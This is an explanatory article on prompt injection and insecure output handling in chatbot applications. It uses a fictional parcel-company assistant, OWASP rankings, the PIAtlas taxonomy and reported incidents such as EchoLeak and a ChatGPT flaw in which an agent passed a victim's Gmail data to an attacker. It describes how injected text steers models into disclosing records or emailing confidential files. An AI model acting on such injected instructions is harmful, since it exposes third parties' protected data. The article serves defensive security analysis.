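# Prompt injection and insecure output handling: how chatbots leak protected data while infrastructure controls hold

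## How a chatbot handles text and what infrastructure controls check

Prompt injection and insecure output handling are two security flaws in applications that run on large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the intentions of the application's developer or user. Insecure output handling means passing the model's output to a browser, database or other program without the checks that untrusted input gets. Both can disclose protected data, meaning information the recipient has no right to have.

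Both flaws appear on a risk list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a US nonprofit foundation. OWASP's original Top 10 covers web application security, and since 2023 a second list has covered software that uses language models, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains. The third edition of the language model list, which OWASP (2026) released in August 2026, ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, and improper output handling, its current name for insecure output handling, tenth. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, the previous edition's entry on that risk, covers personal details, health and financial records, credentials such as passwords, and confidential business data.

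Prompt injection would have missed the top ten if this list ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says the count is low because security teams work hard against prompt injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases.

### The parts of the application

A fictional parcel company runs a support assistant on its website. Customers log in, open a chat page and type questions about their deliveries. The assistant reaches company data through a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. This account can read 200,000 customer records, the company's help pages and the emails that customers send to its support address. The web page that displays the replies renders certain marks in the model's text as bold type, clickable links and images.

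This arrangement is ordinary. *Function calling*, a developer guide from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, lists access to a user's account details and refunds for a lost order among the things a developer might connect to a model. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, has advice for organisations whose assistants connect to email, files and ticketing systems.

A language model works on tokens rather than words. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Details that a person would overlook can change the tokens, so "red" with a space before it can become a different token from "red" without one. The model receives all text as tokens, whether a customer typed it, a developer wrote it or a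 database supplied it.

A model learns to continue a sequence of tokens during training. Anthropic's *Glossary* outlines this process for Claude. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a large body of text to predict the next word from the words before it. After pretraining alone, a model is often poor at answering questions or following instructions, so the developer trains it further, partly on people's rankings of sample answers, until it behaves like a helpful assistant.

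After this training, the model still generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes P(next token | all tokens so far), a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The chosen token may not be the most likely one, because a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

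The model continues a row of tokens called the context, which is all the text that the application supplies for one reply. It opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. At the parcel company, these might set the assistant's name and tone, limit it to questions about deliveries and tell it when to hand a customer over to staff. Users normally do not see the system prompt, which can be long. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with Anthropic's coding assistant in which the system prompt takes up 4,200 tokens, or about 3,000 words.

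The conversation follows the system prompt, and the application sends it as a series of messages, each labelled with a role. In OpenAI's *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models*, the roles are system, user, assistant and tool. The labels and the boundaries between messages also take up tokens, which OpenAI counts as part of the input. The model therefore receives the developer's instructions, the labels and everybody else's words as one sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that developers join their own instructions with other content in a single prompt, and that the model predicts the next token from the text so far.

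A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the application resends all of it at every turn. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next one, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. Everything in the request, including documents and tool results, counts towards a fixed maximum, as does the reply itself. For several current Claude models, the maximum is a million tokens. The parcel company's data would not fit, because even at 50 tokens each, 200,000 customer records come to ten million tokens. The application therefore has to select what goes into the context, which it can do in two ways.

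One is retrieval, which means searching a document store and placing the passages found in the context before the model answers. The model need not take part in the search. When a question arrives, ordinary software can compare it with the documents and send the model the question and the closest passages. At the parcel company, the store holds the help pages and the customers' emails.

The other way is a tool, a function in the application that the model's output can trigger. The developer describes in the context what each tool does and what inputs it needs. To request a tool, the model produces structured text with the tool's name and the inputs to use. The application runs the corresponding code and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. One answer may take several such rounds. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on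 its own". Other software queries the database, sends the email or writes the file. The model receives only the tool's description and the result, never the code behind it.

The customer does not see most of this text, because the chat page shows only their question and the assistant's reply. The rest of the context, called the hidden context, consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the retrieved documents.

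### The infrastructure controls

Infrastructure controls are the conventional protections of the networks, machines, accounts and databases around the application. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the standard American catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts security and privacy controls into 20 families, which range from access control to staff training and the physical protection of buildings. A much smaller set bears on the confidentiality of data. In the NIST practice guide *Data Confidentiality*, Fisher, Craft and colleagues (2024) assembled an example system from commercial products to protect confidentiality, using encryption, access controls, multi-factor login and network protection, among other measures.

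The parcel company uses the controls in the following table.

| Control | What it checks | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | That the server at the far end is genuine and that nobody altered the data on the way | An eavesdropper on a café's wireless network reading a customer's messages |
| Encryption at rest | That whoever opens the stored data has the key | A thief reading customer records from a stolen disk |
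| Firewall | Where network traffic comes from, where it is going and whether policy allows that connection | A stranger on the internet connecting straight to the database |
| Login | That a person or program presents the right credentials, such as a password and a code from a phone | Someone with a stolen password but not the phone |
| Role permissions | That the account's role allows this operation on this data | A driver's account opening the payroll |
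| Patching | That installed software includes its supplier's corrections for known flaws | An intruder using a published flaw in an old version of the web server |
| Data-loss scanning | Whether outgoing files or messages contain material that matches rules for confidential data | An employee emailing a spreadsheet of card numbers to an outside address |

A firewall is a device or program that controls traffic between networks or hosts with differing security postures, according to one of the definitions in NIST's *firewall* entry. The simplest firewalls compare addresses and connection types with a list of rules. Some also inspect the traffic's contents, but the parcel company's does not.

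A database with role permissions records which roles may read or change which tables. Before running a query, it looks up the role of the account that sent the query. This applies to programs as well as people, so the assistant's service account has a role just as an employee's account does.

Data-loss scanning is the only control in the table that examines the content of outgoing data. It is part of a wider practice usually called data loss prevention. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, following NIST, defines this practice as strategies and programs that detect and prevent the unauthorised use and transmission of sensitive data. According to TechTarget's *data loss prevention (DLP)*, the software applies rules to the content of files and tags what is confidential. A rule might look for sixteen digits in payment card format, or for a label the company attaches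 to internal documents.

Administrators patch systems on a schedule, whereas the other controls run whenever a request comes in. Companies also keep logs, which block nothing by themselves but provide what Fisher and colleagues call a baseline of normal activity. Staff can compare events against this baseline after something has gone wrong.

All these controls protect confidentiality, for which the same guide uses an established definition: "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". Most of the controls in the table deal with the access part of this definition. They establish who or what is asking for data and whether that account may have it.

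### One request from start to finish

Ana opens the parcel company's support page because a parcel due on Tuesday has not arrived. Her browser checks the server's certificate, a digital proof of identity, and sets up an encrypted connection. The firewall lets her traffic through because it goes to the public web server, the only machine that anyone on the internet may contact. Ana enters her password and the code from her phone, and the login system confirms that both belong to her account. The web server's software is up to date because an administrator installed the latest updates the week before.

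She asks where her parcel is. Before passing the question to the model, the application uses the service account to search the document store. The store looks up the account's role, finds that it may read help pages and support emails, and returns two passages: a help page about late deliveries and an email Ana sent on Monday saying that her doorbell is broken. The files are encrypted on the disk, and the storage software, which holds the key, decrypts them as it reads.

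The application now puts the context together. The system prompt goes first, along with descriptions of the tools, including one that looks up a customer's parcels by customer number. The two passages follow, then a line from the login system with Ana's name and customer number, and then her question. The application sends the context over a second encrypted connection to an outside provider, which runs the model on its own computers. The firewall allows this because the provider's address is on the list of permitted destinations. The application also presents a key, which is a login for programs, to identify the parcel company to the provider.

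The model first outputs a request for the parcel tool, with Ana's customer number as the input. The application extracts the number and sends a query to the database through the service account. Another firewall rule permits traffic from the application server to the database. The database checks the service account's credentials and then its role, which allows it to read customer records. The database does not check Ana's own account. It decrypts and returns her record, which shows that the parcel is at a depot ten kilometres away and that a new delivery attempt is due on Thursday. The record also contains her home address and telephone number.

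The application adds the whole record to the context as a tool result and sends everything to the model again. This time the model's continuation is a reply to Ana. It gives the new date, Thursday, in bold, suggests that she leave the driver a note about the doorbell, and includes a link to the tracking page and a small map image. Her address and telephone number are in the context but not in the reply.

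Before the reply leaves the company's network, the data-loss scanner checks it against its rules. The reply contains no card number and no label for internal documents, so the scanner lets it pass. The web server sends it to Ana's browser over the encrypted connection opened at the start of her visit, and the chat page renders the bold date, the link and the map. The database log has a new line for the query, under the name of the service account. If Ana types another question, the application will send it to the model with the conversation so far.

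## Leaks in which no infrastructure control fails

When the parcel company's database returned Ana's record, it checked only the role of the assistant's service account, which covers all 200,000 customer records. The database returned Ana's record rather than a neighbour's because the model had copied her customer number into its request for the parcel tool. No infrastructure control checked that the number was hers.

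This gap supports an argument that a chatbot can leak protected data while every infrastructure control works. The argument has four premises:

1. Infrastructure controls check who connects to a system and which component reads its data.
2. The chatbot is an authorised reader.
3. Text from other people can steer what the chatbot does with the data it has read.
4. The result leaves by a path that the controls permit.

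If all four can hold at once, data can leak with every control working.

### The premises at the parcel company

Viktor, another customer, wants Ana's home address. He logs in with his own password and the code from his phone, then types a chat message that makes the model request Ana's record and repeat her address in the reply.

Suppose a chatbot gives Viktor, a logged-in user, the home address of Ana, a customer. The login system has identified Viktor correctly. The firewall allows his traffic to the public web server, and encryption keeps eavesdroppers out of a conversation to which he is a legitimate party. The database confirms that the service account may read customer records. None of these controls checks what the reply contains. Data-loss scanning does, but its rules look for card numbers and internal labels, not home addresses. The company could add a rule for addresses, but the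 scanner would then also block replies that confirm to Ana where her own parcel is going. The same address is harmless in a reply to Ana and a leak in a reply to Viktor, so a scanner that matches patterns cannot separate the two without a record of who may receive each piece of data.

The second premise holds because the company deliberately gave the assistant access to the database so that it could answer questions about deliveries, whereas an intruder would first have to break in. The assistant's role lists the tables it may read but not the purposes for which it may read them. The definition of confidentiality in the NIST guide by Fisher and colleagues covers restrictions on both access and disclosure, but the role enforces only those on access. Once the record is in the context, only the application or the model can restrict its disclosure.

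The parcel company's application takes the customer number from the model's output and puts it into a query without checking that it belongs to the customer who logged in. This is insecure output handling, so Viktor's leak involves both this flaw and prompt injection.

Only the third premise concerns the behaviour of language models. The model receives the system prompt and Viktor's message as one sequence of tokens. Training makes it likely, but not certain, that the model will follow the developer's instructions when Viktor's message conflicts with them. The argument holds even if the model fails to do so only occasionally, because Viktor can try more than once. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to design the surrounding system on the assumption that something will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary.

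A chatbot can leak data without an attacker and without any infrastructure control failing. If the model gets one digit of a customer number wrong, the customer may receive a stranger's address. Prompt injection matters because it lets an outsider choose whose data the chatbot reveals.

As for the fourth premise, the reply to Viktor travels over the same kind of encrypted connection as every other reply, and the company cannot block that path without shutting down the chat page. Assistants with more tools have more such paths. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described a case in which Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, exfiltrated files (transferred them to an outside party). Its agents could send email to the user's inbox without approval. Few companies would think to block email from an assistant to its own user, but such email can contain links and images that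 point to outside addresses.

All four premises therefore hold for Viktor's visit. His visit adds a line to the database log under the service account's name, in the same form as the line from Ana's. An administrator who reads it will see an authorised account running an authorised query.

### Whether a broad service account is a failed control

A security engineer could reply that a control did fail, because the company should not have given a support assistant an account that can read 200,000 records to answer a question about one. Least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the access its current task needs, is much older than chatbots and appears in NIST's catalogue of controls. On this view, the company set up its database badly, and the language model is incidental.

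Excessive agency, OWASP's term for flaws that let a model's output trigger damaging actions, rose from sixth to third in its 2026 list. OWASP names excessive permissions as one of the main causes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites a 2025 IBM report in which 13% of organisations reported breaches related to AI, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The corresponding share among organisations that had no breach is not given. If nearly all of them also lacked such controls, the 97% would be weak evidence about causes.

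The objection succeeds against Viktor's leak, because the company had a conventional remedy and did not use it. If the assistant had been able to read only the logged-in customer's record, Viktor could have steered the model as he liked and obtained only his own address. The database enforced the role correctly, so no control malfunctioned, but that did not protect Ana.

The objection does not apply when the assistant's access is already as narrow as its task allows. For example, an assistant that summarises a manager's inbox might read only what the manager may read. The inbox contains a confidential message from the finance department and a message from a stranger, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. When the manager asks for a summary of the day's mail, both messages belong in the model's context. If the stranger's text steers the model into sending the finance figures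 to an outside address, the disclosure is unauthorised even though the assistant was allowed to read both messages. Narrower read access would prevent the leak only by stopping the assistant from doing its job. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, had this structure.

The engineer can object instead that the assistant should not have been able to reach that outside address. Restricting outbound access is often sound engineering. But if the absence of any measure that would have stopped a leak counts as a failed control, then every leak involves a failed control by definition, and the term no longer distinguishes one kind of leak from another. The four premises concern the controls that organisations had before they installed a chatbot. An organisation can have all of these in place, with sensible settings, and still be exposed. How much of the exposure comes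 from broad accounts and how much from the model's mixing of trusted and untrusted text varies by application.

The inbox assistant is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it on behalf of someone who doesn't. The manager's permissions are correct, the assistant uses them correctly when it reads, and the stranger never acquires any permissions.

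### Cases at the boundary

A leak fits the four premises if the infrastructure controls worked as configured and text steered the model into disclosing the data. Several well-known kinds of leak meet only one of these conditions.

The hardest case to classify is a ChatGPT flaw that Check Point Research, part of a security company, published on 8 September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in containers, closed-off environments meant to keep each account's work separate. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave these containers no direct access to the internet. Containers belonging to different accounts got software packages through the same internal service. Each container could attach small pieces of information to an item in that service and read what others had attached, so the service worked as a shared clipboard between accounts.

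An attacker could use this channel to leave a task that the victim's session carried out with the victim's permissions. In one of Check Point's tests, ChatGPT retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. The victim saw a normal reply, and the only sign of trouble was a label beside it, which ChatGPT logged after it had read the mail. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service.

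Check Point called the flaw "coerced insider" because, as TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains, it relies on persuading the agent rather than on abusing a vulnerability. That explains only how the mail was read, with an authorised assistant using valid permissions for the wrong person. Delivering the task and extracting the data both depended on a connection between environments that should have had none, and separating accounts is an infrastructure control. OpenAI's repair was also to infrastructure. Check Point traces a later compromise of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to the same shared service. The case therefore supports the second and third premises but is not an example of a leak in which every control held.

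Another widely reported finding of 2026 is less closely related to the argument. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, the security researcher HD Moore (2026) described planting canary tokens, fake secrets that raise an alarm when somebody uses them, in two million AI prompts. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moore's team sent the prompts between July and November. The secrets included passwords, unique web addresses and access keys for empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, so any later use of it identified where the leak had occurred.

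Moore found that intruders had breached at least three inference providers, which run models for others. In the largest breach, the intruders took about 200 of the Amazon keys during a few short periods in late October. One key that Moore planted on 21 October was in use the next day and still in use three weeks later. None of the three providers noticed until Moore told them in November.

These breaches are failures of infrastructure at a supplier. The intruders took the prompts as they would any other data, without having to manipulate a model. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a remark that sums up the problem for customers who rely on a provider's data settings: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

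Moore's other findings involved no intruder. Some resellers that pass prompts on to providers could view and keep them through ordinary logging. One Chinese AI laboratory fetched the planted web addresses from more than half of the prompts it received between July and October, including about two-thirds of those whose senders had asked for no data collection or no retention. The recipients had technical access and used it in ways the customer had not expected or had refused. Such conduct can expose data without any failure in the customer's firewall or encryption, but it does not satisfy the third premise and is not prompt injection under any reasonable definition.

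OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, responded on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It announced that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, its term for the access points to particular models. Some of the withdrawals were precautionary. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, so the public could not tell whether they were the three that Moore found to be breached.

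The parcel company is exposed in the same way, because it sends Ana's address to an outside provider every time she asks about a parcel. Encryption protects the address in transit, but the provider has to decrypt it to run the model. A breach at the provider would disclose the address even if the assistant never gave a wrong reply.

A simpler boundary case is an employee pasting confidential text into a public chatbot. The company's controls may all be working, although a data-loss scanner might catch some of the text. The employee discloses the text by submitting it, regardless of what the model does later. People may then read it. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts could include sensitive personal information. Neither case involves prompt injection, so defences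 against it do not help. Staff training and rules about which services employees may use address the employee's leak.

The remaining case concerns a user whose own permissions are too wide. An office worker asks the company's assistant what a colleague earns, and the assistant finds the answer in a payroll file that someone once shared with the whole company by mistake. The worker could already have opened the file but did not know it existed, so the error led to a disclosure only when the assistant found the file. The engineer's objection holds fully in this case, because nobody has steered the model against its developer's intentions and the fix is to correct the file's permissions.

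### How often it happens

The argument establishes that such leaks are possible, but not whether they are common. OWASP has made the largest attempt so far to count incidents. Earlier editions of its list for language model applications relied on practitioners' judgement, but the 2026 edition also drew on thousands of real incidents. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to sort.

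OWASP combined these data with a vote among practitioners. The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells security testing. Prompt injection came first in the vote and overall, despite its low incident count.

Those weights do not obviously explain why prompt injection ranks first. If OWASP had simply averaged ranks, prompt injection, which came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 or worse. An entry that came second in both would have scored 2 and ranked above it. Sensitive information disclosure finished second overall, and Invicti describes it as the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. Prompt injection's first place must therefore come from something other than an average of ranks,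 such as a very large lead in the vote or an adjustment for its low count.

OWASP attributes the low count to the work of security teams and calls this a "defense effect". Invicti gives this effect as the main reason prompt injection, the oldest and best-known flaw specific to language models, kept the top position.

A simpler explanation is that practitioners overrate the risk of prompt injection. They attack and defend these systems daily, so they know the danger but also have a professional interest in it. Practitioners ranked misinformation, OWASP's term for false or unsupported output that appears credible, near the bottom, while the incident record placed it near the top. OWASP concluded that the voters had underestimated it and moved it up two places, to seventh. When the incident record placed prompt injection lower than the vote did, OWASP concluded instead that the record was misleading.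 Both conclusions may be correct. But if OWASP treats many incidents as evidence of high risk and few incidents as evidence that defenders are busy, the incident count cannot lower the ranking of any risk that practitioners already fear.

A third possibility is that many leaks go unrecorded. Viktor's leak would leave a normal line in a database log. A company that discovered it might fix its own assistant without telling anyone, and public vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in products that many organisations use. The classification of recorded leaks is also uncertain. An incident in which injected text makes an assistant email a confidential file could count as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. If a classifier files it under its result rather than its cause, prompt injection appears rarer than it is.

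The number of recorded incidents equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and by the share of successes that someone detects and reports. The invented figures in this table show how each explanation could lead to the same count.

| Explanation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successful leaks | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence works | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
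| Few people try | 500 | 20% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Most leaks go unnoticed | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

OWASP's database supplies only the last column. To separate the first two explanations, researchers would need counts of blocked attempts and of the conversations in which they occurred. They could also compare similar assistants with strong and weak defences. The poorly defended assistants should leak far more often if defence keeps the count down, but both groups should leak rarely if few people try. Even then, a count of incidents would not measure harm, since one leak may expose a single address and another an entire mailbox.

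While the frequency of these leaks remains unknown, companies can still use the advice in OWASP (2026) from Steve Wilson, who founded the list. He recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable limits on what it can access and do. The case for these limits depends partly on how much harm a single leak would do, so they can be justified even if leaks are rare. Frequency matters more when a company is deciding how to divide its spending between preventing prompt injection and, say, correcting file permissions.

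Moore's method suggests a way to estimate how many leaks go unnoticed. His three breached providers did not know about their breaches until he told them, so even conventional intrusions can go unrecorded for months. A company could add invented customers to the database that its assistant reads, each with an email address used nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses would reveal an otherwise undetected leak. To tell whether prompt injection was the cause, investigators would also need the stored context of the conversation in which the assistant read that record.

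## Prompt injection

Viktor's chat message and the stranger's email to the manager are both prompt injections, because each makes a model act against what the developer or user intended. NIST's *prompt injection* entry defines this as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from "a higher-trust party such as the application designer". David C locates the flaw in the application instead, because developers treat the model's reply as if a firm boundary had separated the untrusted input from the trusted prompt.

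Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define prompt injection in symbols in *SoK*, a survey of the field. The context is C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is everything else the application supplies, such as retrieved documents and tool results. The model is supposed to follow the instructions in s and u and treat d purely as content. An attacker inserts a text x into u or an item in d. The injection succeeds if the reply breaks a rule in s or goes against the user's original request in u. Because the model chooses tokens partly at random, no x is certain to succeed, so the attacker looks for the x most likely to.

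An injection is direct if x is in u and indirect if x is in d. Viktor's was direct, and it could only violate the developer's intentions, because the request in u was his own. In an indirect injection, the attacker needs no account and may never see the chat page. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the application. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses.

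### Origin

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was asked to translate a text but followed commands in the text instead. A day later Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old flaw in database software. That same week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions.

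*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) describes two attacks on GPT-3. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the application's task with another. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal the application's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both.

Up to this point, the attacker was usually the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion software and their own test applications. They compared a model's processing of retrieved text to a computer running arbitrary code. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim and theirs is the only account involved, whereas the login system at least has a record of the attacker's account in a direct injection.

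### Jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an attack on the safety rules that a developer has trained into a model, such as a refusal to help make weapons. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and prompt injection by its method, which is overriding the instructions of an application or user. A single message can be both, or only one of them. Someone who gets forbidden content out of a model that has no system prompt has jailbroken it without prompt injection, because there was no trusted instruction to override. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks no safety rule.

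In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison objected that a NIST report had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The distinction matters because a model that resisted every jailbreak could still leak data. A delivery assistant, for example, has to state home addresses, so it could give Ana's address to Viktor.

### The PIAtlas classification

Damianakis and Psounis sort injections into six classes by how the text subverts the model, regardless of how it arrived or what the attacker wanted. Each class in their classification, PIAtlas, corresponds to one thing an attacker can change while asking for the same result.

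The survey covers 444,498 attack instructions collected from twenty public datasets. A language model labelled 8,663 of them, and its labels agreed closely with those one author assigned by hand to a sample of 300. The table compares templates from thirteen benchmarks (standard test sets) with templates from LLMail-Inject, a contest whose entrants attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. One template can belong to several classes.

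| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role in which the model replies | 14% | 4% |
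| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks under-represent what attackers do against a live defence. However, one benchmark supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates, and it contains almost nothing from the last four classes. Without it, social engineering rises to roughly 52%, fairly close to the contest's 67%. Obfuscation rises to only about 9%, so the gap for obfuscation is real, at least for email assistants.

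The number of classes, six, is provisional. In PIAtlas, the 1,488 categories of 44 earlier schemes required no seventh class, but the scheme would need one if an attack worked through something the six don't cover. PIAtlas also maps thirteen disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, none of which needed more than three classes. In many of them, the decisive trick was how the text reached the model or how the data got out, which PIAtlas deliberately excludes.

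### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose an employee at the parcel company searches for a customer named O'Brien, and the software builds its query by pasting the name between quotation marks:

`SELECT status FROM parcels WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

When a program inserts a name like O'Brien directly into a quoted string in a SQL command, the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name. It then tries to interpret the remaining letters as part of the command and reports an error. Here, data has accidentally become part of the command. In SQL injection, an attacker makes this happen on purpose, with text that forms a valid command.

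A parameterised query prevents this:

`SELECT status FROM parcels WHERE surname = ?`

The software sends the name separately from the command, which has a question mark in the name's place. The database interprets the command before it uses the name, then compares the name with the surnames in the table. Because the operation is already fixed, no characters in the name can change it.

In 2022, Willison hoped for a similar arrangement in language models, with one input for the instruction and others for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, and that injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison considered such a separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available.

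A model has no stage at which it fixes the operation before the data arrives. If an application asks for a summary of an email, the model computes every token of the summary from the request and the email together. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, locate the mixing in attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. The model represents each token j as a list of numbers, vⱼ, and gives it a weight, αⱼ. Attention then adds everything up:

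result = Σ αⱼvⱼ (trusted tokens) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (untrusted tokens)

Both sums go into the same result, which the model uses to compute its reply or tool call. The architecture doesn't require the model to keep the two sums separate.

Removing the email's influence on the summary would prevent the injection, but it would also make the summary useless. The application uses a language model because it needs the email's content interpreted, whereas a database can look up a name like O'Brien without interpreting it.

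### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes the incident behind the term. About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, ran a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing information.

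Each part had done what its programmers intended. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission from Tymshare, with no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare's first repair let programs switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct output to it.

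This remedy works for the compiler because its code writes statistics and debugging output in separate steps, and a programmer can attach the right authority to each. It would also have stopped Viktor if the login system, rather than the model, had selected the record that the parcel tool could open. The inbox assistant is harder to fix because the model processes the manager's instruction and the stranger's message together when it produces a request to send an email, with no separate step in the code for each.

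### The argument that the flaw may be permanent

David C made the case for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. It has four premises:

1. An application puts the developer's instructions and untrusted content into one prompt.
2. The model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and only predicts the next token.
3. SQL injection and similar flaws have complete repairs because those repairs enforce the distinction in the machine.
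4. The defences available for models, such as detecting injections, marking data and training models to give priority to instructions, lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it.

David C concludes from these premises that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. The premises show only that the known complete fix is unavailable. Concluding "never" would also require assuming that no other complete fix exists and that future models will work in the same way. David C assumes neither and writes of "a good chance", which is about as much as the premises support.

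Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The history of SQL injection shows why prompt injection is urgent. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. The attacks declined because a complete fix existed and developers eventually adopted it.

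### Objections

Training might teach a model the distinction that its architecture lacks, since a learned skill can be very reliable without being built in. This is an objection to the fourth premise, that an overlay is necessarily incomplete.

Pant and colleagues try to prove that it is incomplete. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

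½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of representation have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the observer would still be wrong 1% of the time. The overlap is certain at the model's input, where the word "the" has the same representation in a system prompt as in an email. Later layers combine each token with its surroundings, including the role labels, and training could push the two distributions apart there. For those layers Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains. They argue that the assumption is mild, but it is the very point in dispute.

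The security property in their main theorem is also a poor measure of resistance to injection. It requires a model's decisions about tools and refusals to stay exactly the same when untrusted text changes form but keeps its meaning. A model whose chance of calling a tool rose from 0.1% to 0.2% after a rewording would violate it, while a model that carried out every stranger's instruction, however worded, would satisfy it. The theorem therefore does not show that training must fail to prevent injection. But the objection does not refute David C either, because nobody has shown that a trained model separates instructions from data completely, and Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements in which widely used models did not separate them reliably.

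Engineers could also build the separation into the model, which would make the second premise false. Pant and colleagues draw a comparison with ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers exploited this for decades by getting data to run as code, and processor makers later added a way to mark regions of memory as non-executable. Pant and colleagues exempt several designs from their theorem, including models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts and models that block untrusted text from influencing certain decisions.

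This objection refutes any claim that the flaw is inherent in all possible models, but not David C's premise, which is about current ones. The precedent is also less encouraging than it looks, because running code is a distinct event that a processor can block, while a model has no corresponding event for acting on a sentence. A design that let an email shape the summary but never a tool request would also be of little use to a manager who wants the assistant to accept the meeting times the email proposes.

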